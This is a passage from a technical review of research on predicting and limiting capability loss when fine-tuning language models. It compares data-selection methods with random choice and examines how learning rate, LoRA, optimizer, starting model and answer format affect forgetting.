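- **Dynamic-critical:** the floor is low but uncertainty shrinks slowly, so a good forecast needs a longer trial run. Their example is GSM8K, the school mathematics test.
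- **Noise-dominant:** the floor is so high that neither dataset statistics nor a longer trial run helps much. They expect this with very noisy labels or data far from anything the model knows.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA. The tasks included SST-2, GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA and summarisation. For each task and trial length, they made 1,500 runs that differed only in their random choices, then fitted a power law with a floor to the variance of the results. As trials got longer, variance shrank quickly for static-sufficient tasks and slowly for dynamic-critical ones. Dataset statistics did nearly as well as the full set of features on static-sufficient tasks, while signals from training helped mainly on dynamic-critical tasks.

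The differences in speed are weak evidence, because Luo, Wang and Tang assigned the regimes after fitting the curves, so a task counts as static-sufficient largely because its variance shrank quickly. They also adjusted the measurements so that the variance could never rise with a longer trial run.

The power law fits only loosely. Averaged over tasks, the remaining uncertainty was 29.8% after 25 steps, 22.1% after 50, 11.5% after 100 and 9.7% after 200, which gives exponents of 0.43, 0.94 and 0.25 for the three doublings. A floor would explain why the decline slows at the end, but no mixture of power laws and floors would make it speed up in the middle. The early points may belong to an initial phase that the theory does not cover, and the fits usually leave out the first one or two points.

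The regimes might still be useful as a rough guide. Regime assignments based on 100 steps matched those based on all the data for 90% of tasks, compared with 69% for 25 steps.

### Where alignment data might fall

No one appears to have tested which regime alignment data belong to. Luo, Wang and Tang included no refusal or preference data. They used TruthfulQA to test truthfulness, which is different from training a model to refuse.

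How closely a dataset determines the loss probably depends on the ability at risk as well as the data. When Huang and Xie each fine-tuned s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, their results nearly matched on GPQA but ended 26 points apart on MATH500. The dataset might therefore determine the loss in science knowledge fairly well and the loss in mathematics poorly. However, the two teams may have used different code or token limits, so the difference could have nothing to do with chance. Xie's own two runs on 600 original examples also ended 12.6 points apart. If chance alone caused that gap, the standard deviation between runs would be about 9 points, and no static measure could predict a single run more closely than that.

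Researchers could help settle whether dataset statistics are enough by training one reasoning model on DirectRefusal, SafeChain and STAR-1, with ten seeds for each, and comparing the spread between seeds with the differences between datasets. In Huang's results, DirectRefusal and SafeChain differed by 24 points in average accuracy. If seeds changed the average by only a point or two, dataset statistics could in principle predict most of that difference. If seeds changed it by 9 points, a forecaster would need a trial run, perhaps a long one, with the same seed and batch order as the real run. Testing each model on mathematics after 100 steps would also provide the baseline that TuneAhead lacks.

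## Data selection methods against random choice

Testing a forecast directly requires a record of many fine-tuning runs, but research on data selection has already tested many similar scores indirectly. A selection method scores every example in a large pool and trains a model on the best-scoring ones. If the score reflects what an example does to the model, the chosen examples should work better than the same number drawn at random. Nearly all of these experiments use general instruction data, and they measure gains rather than losses.

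### What the scores measure

Some scores rate quality in general. AlpaGasus asks GPT-3.5 to grade each example from 1 to 5, while DEITA trains a cheaper grader and skips examples that are too similar to those already chosen. Other methods look for difficulty. The simplest picks the examples with the highest perplexity. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) divides the loss on a response given its prompt by the loss on the response alone:

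$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\log \mathrm{PPL}(y)}.$$

If the two losses are 1.2 and 2.0, the IFD is 0.6. A value near 1 means the prompt hardly helps the model predict the response, and the method picks the examples with the highest values.

Targeted methods need a few examples of the task the model should learn. Embedding methods turn every example into a vector and pick those closest to the target examples. LESS picks examples whose gradients point the same way as those of the target examples.

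### General scores on large pools

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six methods on two pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. They used each method to choose 10,000 examples for training Qwen2-7B or Llama 3 8B, and drew five random sets of the same size. SelectIT has the model itself grade the data, while DiverseEvol and ZIP select for variety. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

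| Method | OpenHermes, Qwen | OpenHermes, Llama | WildChat, Qwen | WildChat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random sets | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Highest cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
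| Long examples from each cluster | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |

If the six methods were no better than random choice, each result would have a one-in-six chance of beating all five random sets, so about 4 of the 24 results should. In fact 5 did, and 10 fell below the worst random set. Tingyu Xia and colleagues found no significant advantage for any method, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. But even a two-point lead on every task would probably not have been significant, because their test seems to pool scores from different tasks, which can be 50 points apart.

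The method in the last row, a simple alternative from the same paper, groups similar examples into clusters and takes long ones from each. It beat every random set for Llama but not for Qwen.

The ranking of methods also changes with the setup. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared selection methods in more than 60 configurations, using LLaMA-7B and four datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. On Dolly, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the responses, only DEITA consistently beat random choice. Random choice came last on MMLU but was competitive on a broader set of tasks.

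Selection can also cost more than it saves. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that training on all 52,000 Alpaca examples costs about $16 in rented hardware, compared with $111 for selection by IFD, $34 for DEITA and $13 for ratings from GPT-3.5. On their largest dataset, DEITA and the GPT-3.5 ratings cost less than full training, but IFD still cost twice as much.

Later work has not settled which general score is best. Some papers still report gains on small pools. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), for example, chose 1% to 15% of Alpaca for LLaMA-7B. Selecting by its own score worked, while selecting at random or by high prompt loss did not. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost to it on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

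### Selection for a known task

Defenders of data selection can reply that "good data" is too vague a goal, and that the methods work better when the developer knows the target task. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They trained Llama 2 7B on examples from a pool of 5.8 million, or from a sample of 200,000 of them. In the first two columns, the targeted methods chose a separate set of 10,000 examples for each of seven tests. In the last column, each method chose one set of 326,000 examples for all seven.

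| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million | One set for all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Embeddings from NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embeddings from GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
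| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

RDS+ beat random choice by 3 to 10 points. It represents each example as a weighted average of last-layer activations from the model to be trained, giving later tokens more weight. It then goes through the target examples in turn, each time adding the most similar example left in the pool. RDS+ improved with pool size, probably because a larger pool contains more close matches. A larger pool also contains more odd examples, which a perplexity ranking can put at the top.

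In the last column, four of the six methods scored below balanced random choice. RDS+ beat the human-curated Tülu 2 mixture, which scored 49.5. When the compute used for selection is included, however, RDS+ outperformed random choice only for sets of about 326,000 examples or more.

LESS needed too much compute to run on the full pool, because it would have had to calculate gradients three times for each of the 5.8 million examples. On the smaller pool it beat plain random choice by 3.3 points, the same lead as in the original LESS experiments, which selected 5% of a pool. But Ivison and colleagues found that LESS scored 5 points above plain random choice on multilingual questions and 7 points below it on coding.

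LESS did much worse in Tingyu Xia's experiments, scoring below every random set in three of four cases. The team had used 1,000 random examples from each pool as the target, so LESS had no particular task to select for. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) instead used known targets, mathematics and coding, with a pool of 197,000 examples. It reports gains over random choice of about 2.4 points for LESS, about 3.0 for RDS+, and 4.9 for its own method, which trains a network to score the examples.

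Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) did the most careful retest, in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They sorted a pool of 198,000 examples into ten groups by distance from a target task, trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group, and measured its loss on the target examples. When they measured distance with LESS's gradients, the loss rose steadily with distance on all five tasks, but distances based on RDS+ or ordinary embeddings predicted the loss poorly.

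On four of the five tasks, the group closest by ordinary embeddings gave a better test score than the group closest by gradients, despite a much higher loss. The ranking of methods changed with the pool. With Dolci Instruct, a newer pool, RDS+ and embeddings matched or beat LESS on reasoning, coding and mathematics in many cases.

Nayak and colleagues also found that random choice often caught up as the selected sets grew from 500 to 10,000 examples. They prove an upper bound on the advantage of ideal selection. The main term in the bound that depends on the number of examples $B$ shrinks as $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the vectors. With the 8,192 dimensions they use, that term falls by only 0.04% between 500 and 10,000 examples, so it cannot explain how quickly random choice catches up unless the data effectively occupy far fewer dimensions, which the team considers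 possible.

### Losses that selection studies leave in their tables

Selection studies rarely discuss capability loss, but some of their tables include the scores before training. In Tingyu Xia's experiments, MMLU scores fell in every run with 10,000 examples. Qwen2-7B started at 70.2 and lost 1.3 to 2.3 points after training on random sets from OpenHermes. It lost 13.5 points after training on the set chosen by IFD, in which prompts averaged only 42 tokens.

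Fine-tuning on the examples with the highest cross-entropy lowered Qwen's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 72.4 to 55.0, while fine-tuning on random sets raised it to about 83. But when the same rule was used to select examples from WildChat, the score rose to 82.0. Unlike perplexity, cross-entropy here is summed over tokens, so the rule favours long responses.

Selecting examples from different clusters of similar examples removed most of the damage. The drop in MMLU shrank from 13.5 points to 3.4 when selecting by IFD, and the GSM8K score rose from 55.0 to 81.1 when selecting for high cross-entropy. This suggests that a narrow set of examples can do harm that can't be detected by scoring examples individually. But clustering also brings in examples with less extreme scores, which could explain part of the recovery.

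Selecting data for one ability can also lead to lower scores on others than random choice does. Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to choose 939,000 examples similar to Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. The model scored 12 points higher on AlpacaEval than one trained on a balanced random selection, but 19 and 21 points lower on two question-answering tests. Without the scores from before training, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap on those two tests is capability loss and how much is a smaller gain.

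Fine-tuning on data chosen for a test can lower a model's score on that test. In experiments by Nayak and colleagues, Qwen3 4B Base scored lower on MMLU-Pro after fine-tuning than before. They suggest that the model had nothing more to learn from the data pool, or that the test had leaked into its pretraining data.

### Why poor selection does not rule out good forecasts

A score can fail as a selection method and still predict something. In Ivison's experiments, choosing the highest-perplexity examples gave results 7 to 11 points below random choice, so high perplexity was clearly a sign of examples to avoid. This fits Harada's finding that less likely datasets brought smaller gains. The scores Diddee and Ippolito tested also seemed informative, because random sets that excluded every example rated highly by any of their methods usually did worst.

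Selection is also a harder test of a scoring method than forecasting in one respect. It picks the examples with the most extreme scores in a pool, and these can be mostly short responses, near-duplicates and errors. A forecaster scores a dataset someone else has put together, where most examples will have ordinary scores.

Differences within a pool can also be much smaller than differences between datasets. In DirectRefusal, for example, every chain of thought is the same sentence. Ranking its examples by the perplexity of that sentence would do little to identify the more damaging ones, but the average perplexity could still distinguish DirectRefusal from a dataset with varied reasoning. IFD and perplexity may therefore still rank whole datasets by capability loss, even where they fail to pick good examples.

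Methods that succeed at targeted selection won't necessarily predict capability loss either. LESS and RDS+ identify examples that help with a task, but most of the examples that help least may be irrelevant to it rather than harmful. Researchers could test this directly by repeating Nayak's experiment with a different target. They would sort safety examples into ten groups by how strongly their gradients oppose those of mathematics problems, train a copy of the model on each group, and measure how much mathematical accuracy each copy loses. Each group should have the same mix of response lengths, because LESS tends to choose shorter examples.

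### Choosing data to preserve old abilities

A few methods select data to limit forgetting, including Bach's filter for medium-sized gradients and a gradient-based method proposed in *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025).

*The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) compares several ways of selecting fine-tuning data. Selecting examples by high loss or by gradients gave the best results on the current task but caused about twice as much forgetting as random selection (8.6 and 9.4 points, against 4.8). These figures are weak evidence because the paper never names its model and refers to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics", which suggests the results were simulated.

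Another approach leaves the new training data alone and selects old material to protect. Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*, first fine-tune a copy of the model without any protection. They then score synthetic examples by how far the copy's predictions have moved from the starting model's. With $p_t$ for the starting model's distribution at token $t$, $q_t$ for the copy's, $H$ for entropy and $\gamma$ for a constant, the score of a text with $T$ tokens is

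$$u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\,e^{-\gamma H(p_t)}.$$

The last factor gives less weight to tokens where the starting model was already uncertain. NADS chooses a varied set of high-scoring examples, then repeats the fine-tuning from the start while training the model to keep its original predictions on those examples.

The NADS score correlates strongly with the rise in loss on the same examples, almost by definition, since $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|q_t)$ is the average rise in loss on tokens drawn from the starting model. Zhang, Wu and Du report that high-scoring examples protect old abilities better than low-scoring ones. In Jin and Ren's earlier experiments, choosing replay examples by how much the model had actually forgotten them worked little better than random replay. NADS also selects for variety and preserves the model's whole distribution over tokens, and either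 might explain the different results. However, it requires a complete trial run, so it measures and then repairs the damage rather than forecasting it.

*Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) describes a method for targeted selection that takes less compute and could be adapted into a forecast. For a small step, training on one example changes the loss on a second as much as training on the second changes the loss on the first. The method therefore trains the model briefly on the target task and measures how the loss on each candidate example changes, instead of testing how each candidate changes the loss on the target task. With Llama 3 8B and a pool of about 37,000 examples, this usually led to a lower loss on the target data than the comparison methods, including LESS.

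A developer could forecast capability loss by briefly training a copy of the starting model on mathematics problems and checking which safety examples become less likely. By the same symmetry, training on those examples should raise the loss on mathematics. One short run would be enough to score any number of safety datasets, without computing gradients for individual examples. But like other first-order estimates, these scores would be of little use if the model already solves the problems with high confidence.

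## How the same data can cause different losses

Anyone who forecasts capability loss from the dataset alone assumes that the rest of the run matters little. Researchers can test this by training on the same data repeatedly while changing the settings, the starting model or the way the benchmark collects answers.

### Learning rate

When Chen and colleagues trained models on the models' own correct answers, a lower learning rate reduced both forgetting and learning. Even ten epochs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ did not bring the models to the target score they reached at 10⁻⁴, though they often forgot a great deal at the higher rate.

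The trade-off was milder when Padmanabhan and colleagues trained models on synthetic news. The table compares two learning rates for full fine-tuning. One gave the best score on questions about the news. The other gave the best score on those questions among rates that kept the losses in instruction following, mathematics and coding to about 5 points each. LoRA used the first of these rates.

| Model | Training | News questions | IFEval | MATH-Hard | HumanEval (coding) |
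|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full, best for news | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full, losses limited | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 20.1 | 85.3 | 20.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full, best for news | 35.1 | 68.1 | 14.7 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full, losses limited | 33.9 | 82.0 | 20.5 | 70.1 |
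| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 31.0 | 80.8 | 19.3 | 67.1 |

After training on the same documents, the Qwen model lost 25 points in mathematics at one learning rate and 5 at the other. The second rate also avoided most of Llama's losses, while lowering its score on the news questions by only 1.2 points. The comparison slightly overstates the second rate's advantage, because the team chose that rate using these same tests.

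### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA also reduced forgetting on the news text, but for the two models in the table, full fine-tuning at the second rate did at least as well on every test. LoRA might have done better with its own learning rate, but the team lacked the resources to search for one. On Qwen2.5 3B, LoRA did better, scoring 45.0 on the news questions and 36.3 in mathematics, compared with 38.5 and 32.7 for full fine-tuning with limited losses. On biomedical text, LoRA did not reduce Qwen2.5 7B's decline in instruction following.

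*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) offers a reason for such mixed results. In its analysis of networks that learn from a fixed teacher network, LoRA reduces interference with the first task only if the hidden units have not yet specialised in it. Once they have, LoRA reuses the specialised units, and the network forgets as much as it does with full fine-tuning.

In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) use the pretrained weights to derive a limit on LoRA updates. Any weight matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. LoRA concentrates its update in a few directions. If one of these is strong enough, adding the update to the pretrained matrix creates a new leading direction that is almost perpendicular to all the original ones. They call this an intruder dimension and find that it drives forgetting.

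Suppose the singular values of a large square random matrix run from 0 to 2. By a standard result, an update that adds one direction stands out from the existing ones only if its strength exceeds 1. Adding a direction of strength 0.9 leaves the largest singular value at about 2. Adding one of strength 2 raises it to 2.5, and the corresponding direction mostly follows the update. If full fine-tuning spread an update of the same total size as the second one evenly over 1,000 directions, each would have a strength of only about 0.06, far below the threshold.

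Real weight matrices are not random, so Xie and Alanwar calculate a threshold $\bar\theta$ for each layer from its measured singular values. An update $BA$ crosses it when its multiplier exceeds

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)},$$

where $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the update's largest singular value and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. When they compared updates of equal size, the layers that crossed the threshold accounted for the forgetting. A rule that keeps updates within the thresholds reduced forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model, with no loss on the new task.

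A forecaster can calculate $\bar\theta$ before training, but $\sigma_1(BA)$ depends on the training run. Staying below the threshold doesn't rule out forgetting. Xie and Alanwar find that full fine-tuning stays far below the threshold in every layer, yet in Padmanabhan's experiments full fine-tuning often caused more forgetting than LoRA. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) reports that a LoRA update's singular values grow during fine-tuning as performance on pretraining data gets worse.

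### The optimizer

AdamW scales the step for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, updates each weight matrix as a whole and moves it as far in the update's weak directions as in its strong ones. *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes nanoGPT (124 million parameters) and Pythia-70M with both optimizers and compares runs that reached the same loss on the new data. The table gives the rise in loss on web text, the kind of data the models were pretrained on.

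| New data | nanoGPT, AdamW | nanoGPT, Muon | Pythia, AdamW | Pythia, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Music | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Chat (Tülu 3) | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Muon caused 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW on nanoGPT and 2.1 times as much on Pythia, but the order of the datasets hardly changed. Mathematics caused the most forgetting and music the least with both optimizers on both models. Code and chat changed places on nanoGPT, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. A forecast made for AdamW would therefore have ranked these datasets fairly well for Muon but badly underestimated the losses.

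Geetika and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from switching optimizers, because the models were pretrained with AdamW. If so, the pretraining optimizer also matters. However, their tables list slightly different starting losses for the two optimizers, which does not quite fit their statement that every run started from the same model.

The same data can cause different losses depending on where a method intervenes in the optimizer. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to label sentiment with codes, using the same examples in the same order for 128 steps. To protect old answers, they removed the part of each update that would, to first order, raise the loss on 48 old examples. The model kept 97.8% of its old answers when they did this to the gradient before Adam processed it, but only 7.1% when they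 did it to the step Adam produced. With no protection, it kept 5.4%. Accuracy on the new task was between 92% and 93% in all three cases. Changing the gradient first also changes the running averages that Adam uses for later steps, which may explain the difference.

The old answers in this test came from only 23 questions. On two other sets of 60 questions, with a stricter test, the models kept 54.6% and 3.7% of the old answers, which confirms the gap between them but leaves the exact percentages uncertain.

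### The starting model

Besides their small Llama and Qwen models, Chen and colleagues trained two larger ones on the answers from Llama 3.3 70B. These are the average drops on other tasks, in points:

| Training task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 27.8 | 5.6 |
| MMLU | 38.5 | 14.6 |
| Countdown | 36.4 | 29.2 |

Both models had the same learning rate, but after training on IFEval, Llama lost five times as much as Qwen on the five other tests. This seems to conflict with Huang's conjecture, because a larger Llama model wrote the training text, which is probably more likely under Llama than under Qwen. Chen's team did not measure that likelihood, however. Some of the difference may also be lost refusals, since two of those tests concern safety. Both models lost at least about as much as smaller models from the same families, even though their learning rate was a twentieth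 as high.

Longer pretraining can make a model lose more capability during fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. It had fallen to about the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

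These checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate was falling, so they differed in more than the number of tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained separate small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate to zero each time. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the rise in perplexity on the pretraining data grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. At high fine-tuning rates, this damage eventually outweighed the benefit of more pretraining, so the fine-tuned model got worse overall. The higher the rate, the fewer pretraining tokens it took to reach that point.

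Random noise in the weights had the same effect. If the noise has mean zero and covariance $\gamma^2\Sigma$, its first-order effects cancel on average, and the loss rises by about

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] \approx \tfrac12\,\gamma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the old loss. The test thus measures average curvature using only forward passes, and a developer could run it on any starting model before training. However, fine-tuning moves the weights in particular directions, where the curvature may be far from average.

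Springer's team did not see the reversal in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 for OLMo-1B when its results began to fall. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had about 1,900. If this ratio determines when the reversal occurs, some widely used models may be close to that point, but the 7B models were trained on too few tokens to test this.

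A scaling law of forgetting would express such trends as a formula in terms of model size, pretraining tokens and fine-tuning settings. The formula could not just add a separate effect for each variable, because the harm from extra pretraining depends on the learning rate. A law fitted to loss on web text would need another step to predict benchmark scores.

### Skills from post-training

Some abilities are more at risk than others, whatever the new data. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that skills that gained more from post-training tended to lose more in later full fine-tuning on news. They measured the gain as the post-trained model's score minus its base model's score. Across seven tests, the correlation between gain and loss was 0.83 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.94 for Qwen2.5 3B, but only 0.56 for Qwen3-8B.

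| Model | Skill | Gained in post-training | Lost after news | Lost after biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 23.5 | 14.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-Hard | 22.4 | 25.4 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HumanEval | 22.6 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 69.7 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-Hard | 15.9 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 26.8 | 8.5 | 6.1 |

The predictor can be computed before training if the base model is available. Because it uses no property of the new data, it can't help choose between two datasets, but it can show which abilities to test. Huang's results fit this pattern, since training on DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it.

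The correlations are weaker on the biomedical text. Calculated in the same way from the published scores, they are 0.71 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.12 for Llama, 0.80 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.19 for Qwen3-8B. The team used lower learning rates on this text for every model except Qwen2.5 3B, so the other models had less loss to predict. A small part of any such correlation also arises because the gain and the later loss are both calculated from the post-trained model's score. If luck raises that score by 3 points, both look 3 points larger.

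### Lost knowledge or lost format

Like the code-trained models that wrapped their answers in Python, a model can score lower because it has stopped using the expected answer format rather than because it has lost knowledge. If its score falls from 80% to 60%, it may have forgotten a quarter of the answers it used to get right, or it may still know them but give them in the wrong format.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran into this problem in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, when they trained models to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions they checked did worse than the starting model on 300 commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points, so even a drop this consistent may not be forgetting. The gain is only five questions, so it is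 safer to conclude that the loss disappeared than that the models improved.

They also counted responses without the requested answer line. These are the results for their released Qwen model, as percentages:

| Test | Score before | Score after | No answer line after | Before, answer line present | After, answer line present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.9 | 83.3 | 18.2 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
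| Commonsense | 82.4 | 75.8 | 22.9 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| Logic | 42.6 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 42.7 | 39.5 |

Among responses with an answer line, the loss in mathematics almost disappears, while more than half of the loss in commonsense and logic remains. This comparison can mislead, because a model may omit the line mostly on questions it is more likely to get wrong. A more cautious method is to calculate the lowest and highest possible accuracy. If 60% of answers are right and 25% are unreadable, the model's accuracy is between 60% and 85%.

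Retesting the original and fine-tuned models in a second format gives better evidence, but the format has to suit the task. Asking for only a letter worked on commonsense questions but pushed the original model's score below chance on logic questions. For multiple-choice questions, a tester can also compare the probabilities the model gives each option, which requires no written answer.

Another test is to reteach the answer format with a few examples that contain none of the missing knowledge. If the score recovers, the model still had the knowledge. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos added a small share of answer-format examples to the training data of their Gpt-OSS model, commonsense responses without an answer line fell from 83% to 26%. But the commonsense score stayed at about 53, compared with 63 before any fine-tuning, so missing answer lines do not explain most of the drop.

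The choice of old questions can even reverse the comparison between ordinary training and replay. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, the model learned to label sentiment in ordinary words. On one set of old questions, ordinary training preserved 47.8% of the answers and replay preserved 100%. On the other sets, which required the response to end correctly, ordinary training preserved 99.4% and replay preserved 90.4%.

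When a model stops using a format, that is still a loss for users whose software requires it, and IFEval tests whether a model follows the format it was given. But this kind of loss may be predictable from the form of the fine-tuning responses, while lost knowledge probably depends more on how training changes the weights behind that knowledge.

### What a forecast needs besides the data

| Input | Known before training? |
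|---|---|
| Learning rate, number of steps, optimizer, LoRA or full fine-tuning | Yes, the developer chooses them |
| Optimizer and number of tokens used in pretraining | Only if the model's creator has disclosed them |
| Each skill's gain from post-training | Yes, if the base model is available |
| The starting model's sensitivity to noise | Yes, from forward passes |
| Test questions, answer format and token limit | Yes |
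| How far and in which directions the weights will move | No, though a trial run gives an early estimate |
| How often the fine-tuned model will break the answer format | No, though a trial run may show it |
| The effect of the random seed | No |

Most of these inputs are known before training, but a forecaster also has to know how they interact with the data. A developer who always uses the same starting model, settings and tests avoids much of this problem and only has to compare datasets under those conditions.

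Even when the data and training configuration are fixed, differences between random seeds limit how accurately the loss can be predicted. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one Qwen configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the run that scored 68.7, 41% of responses lacked the answer line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.
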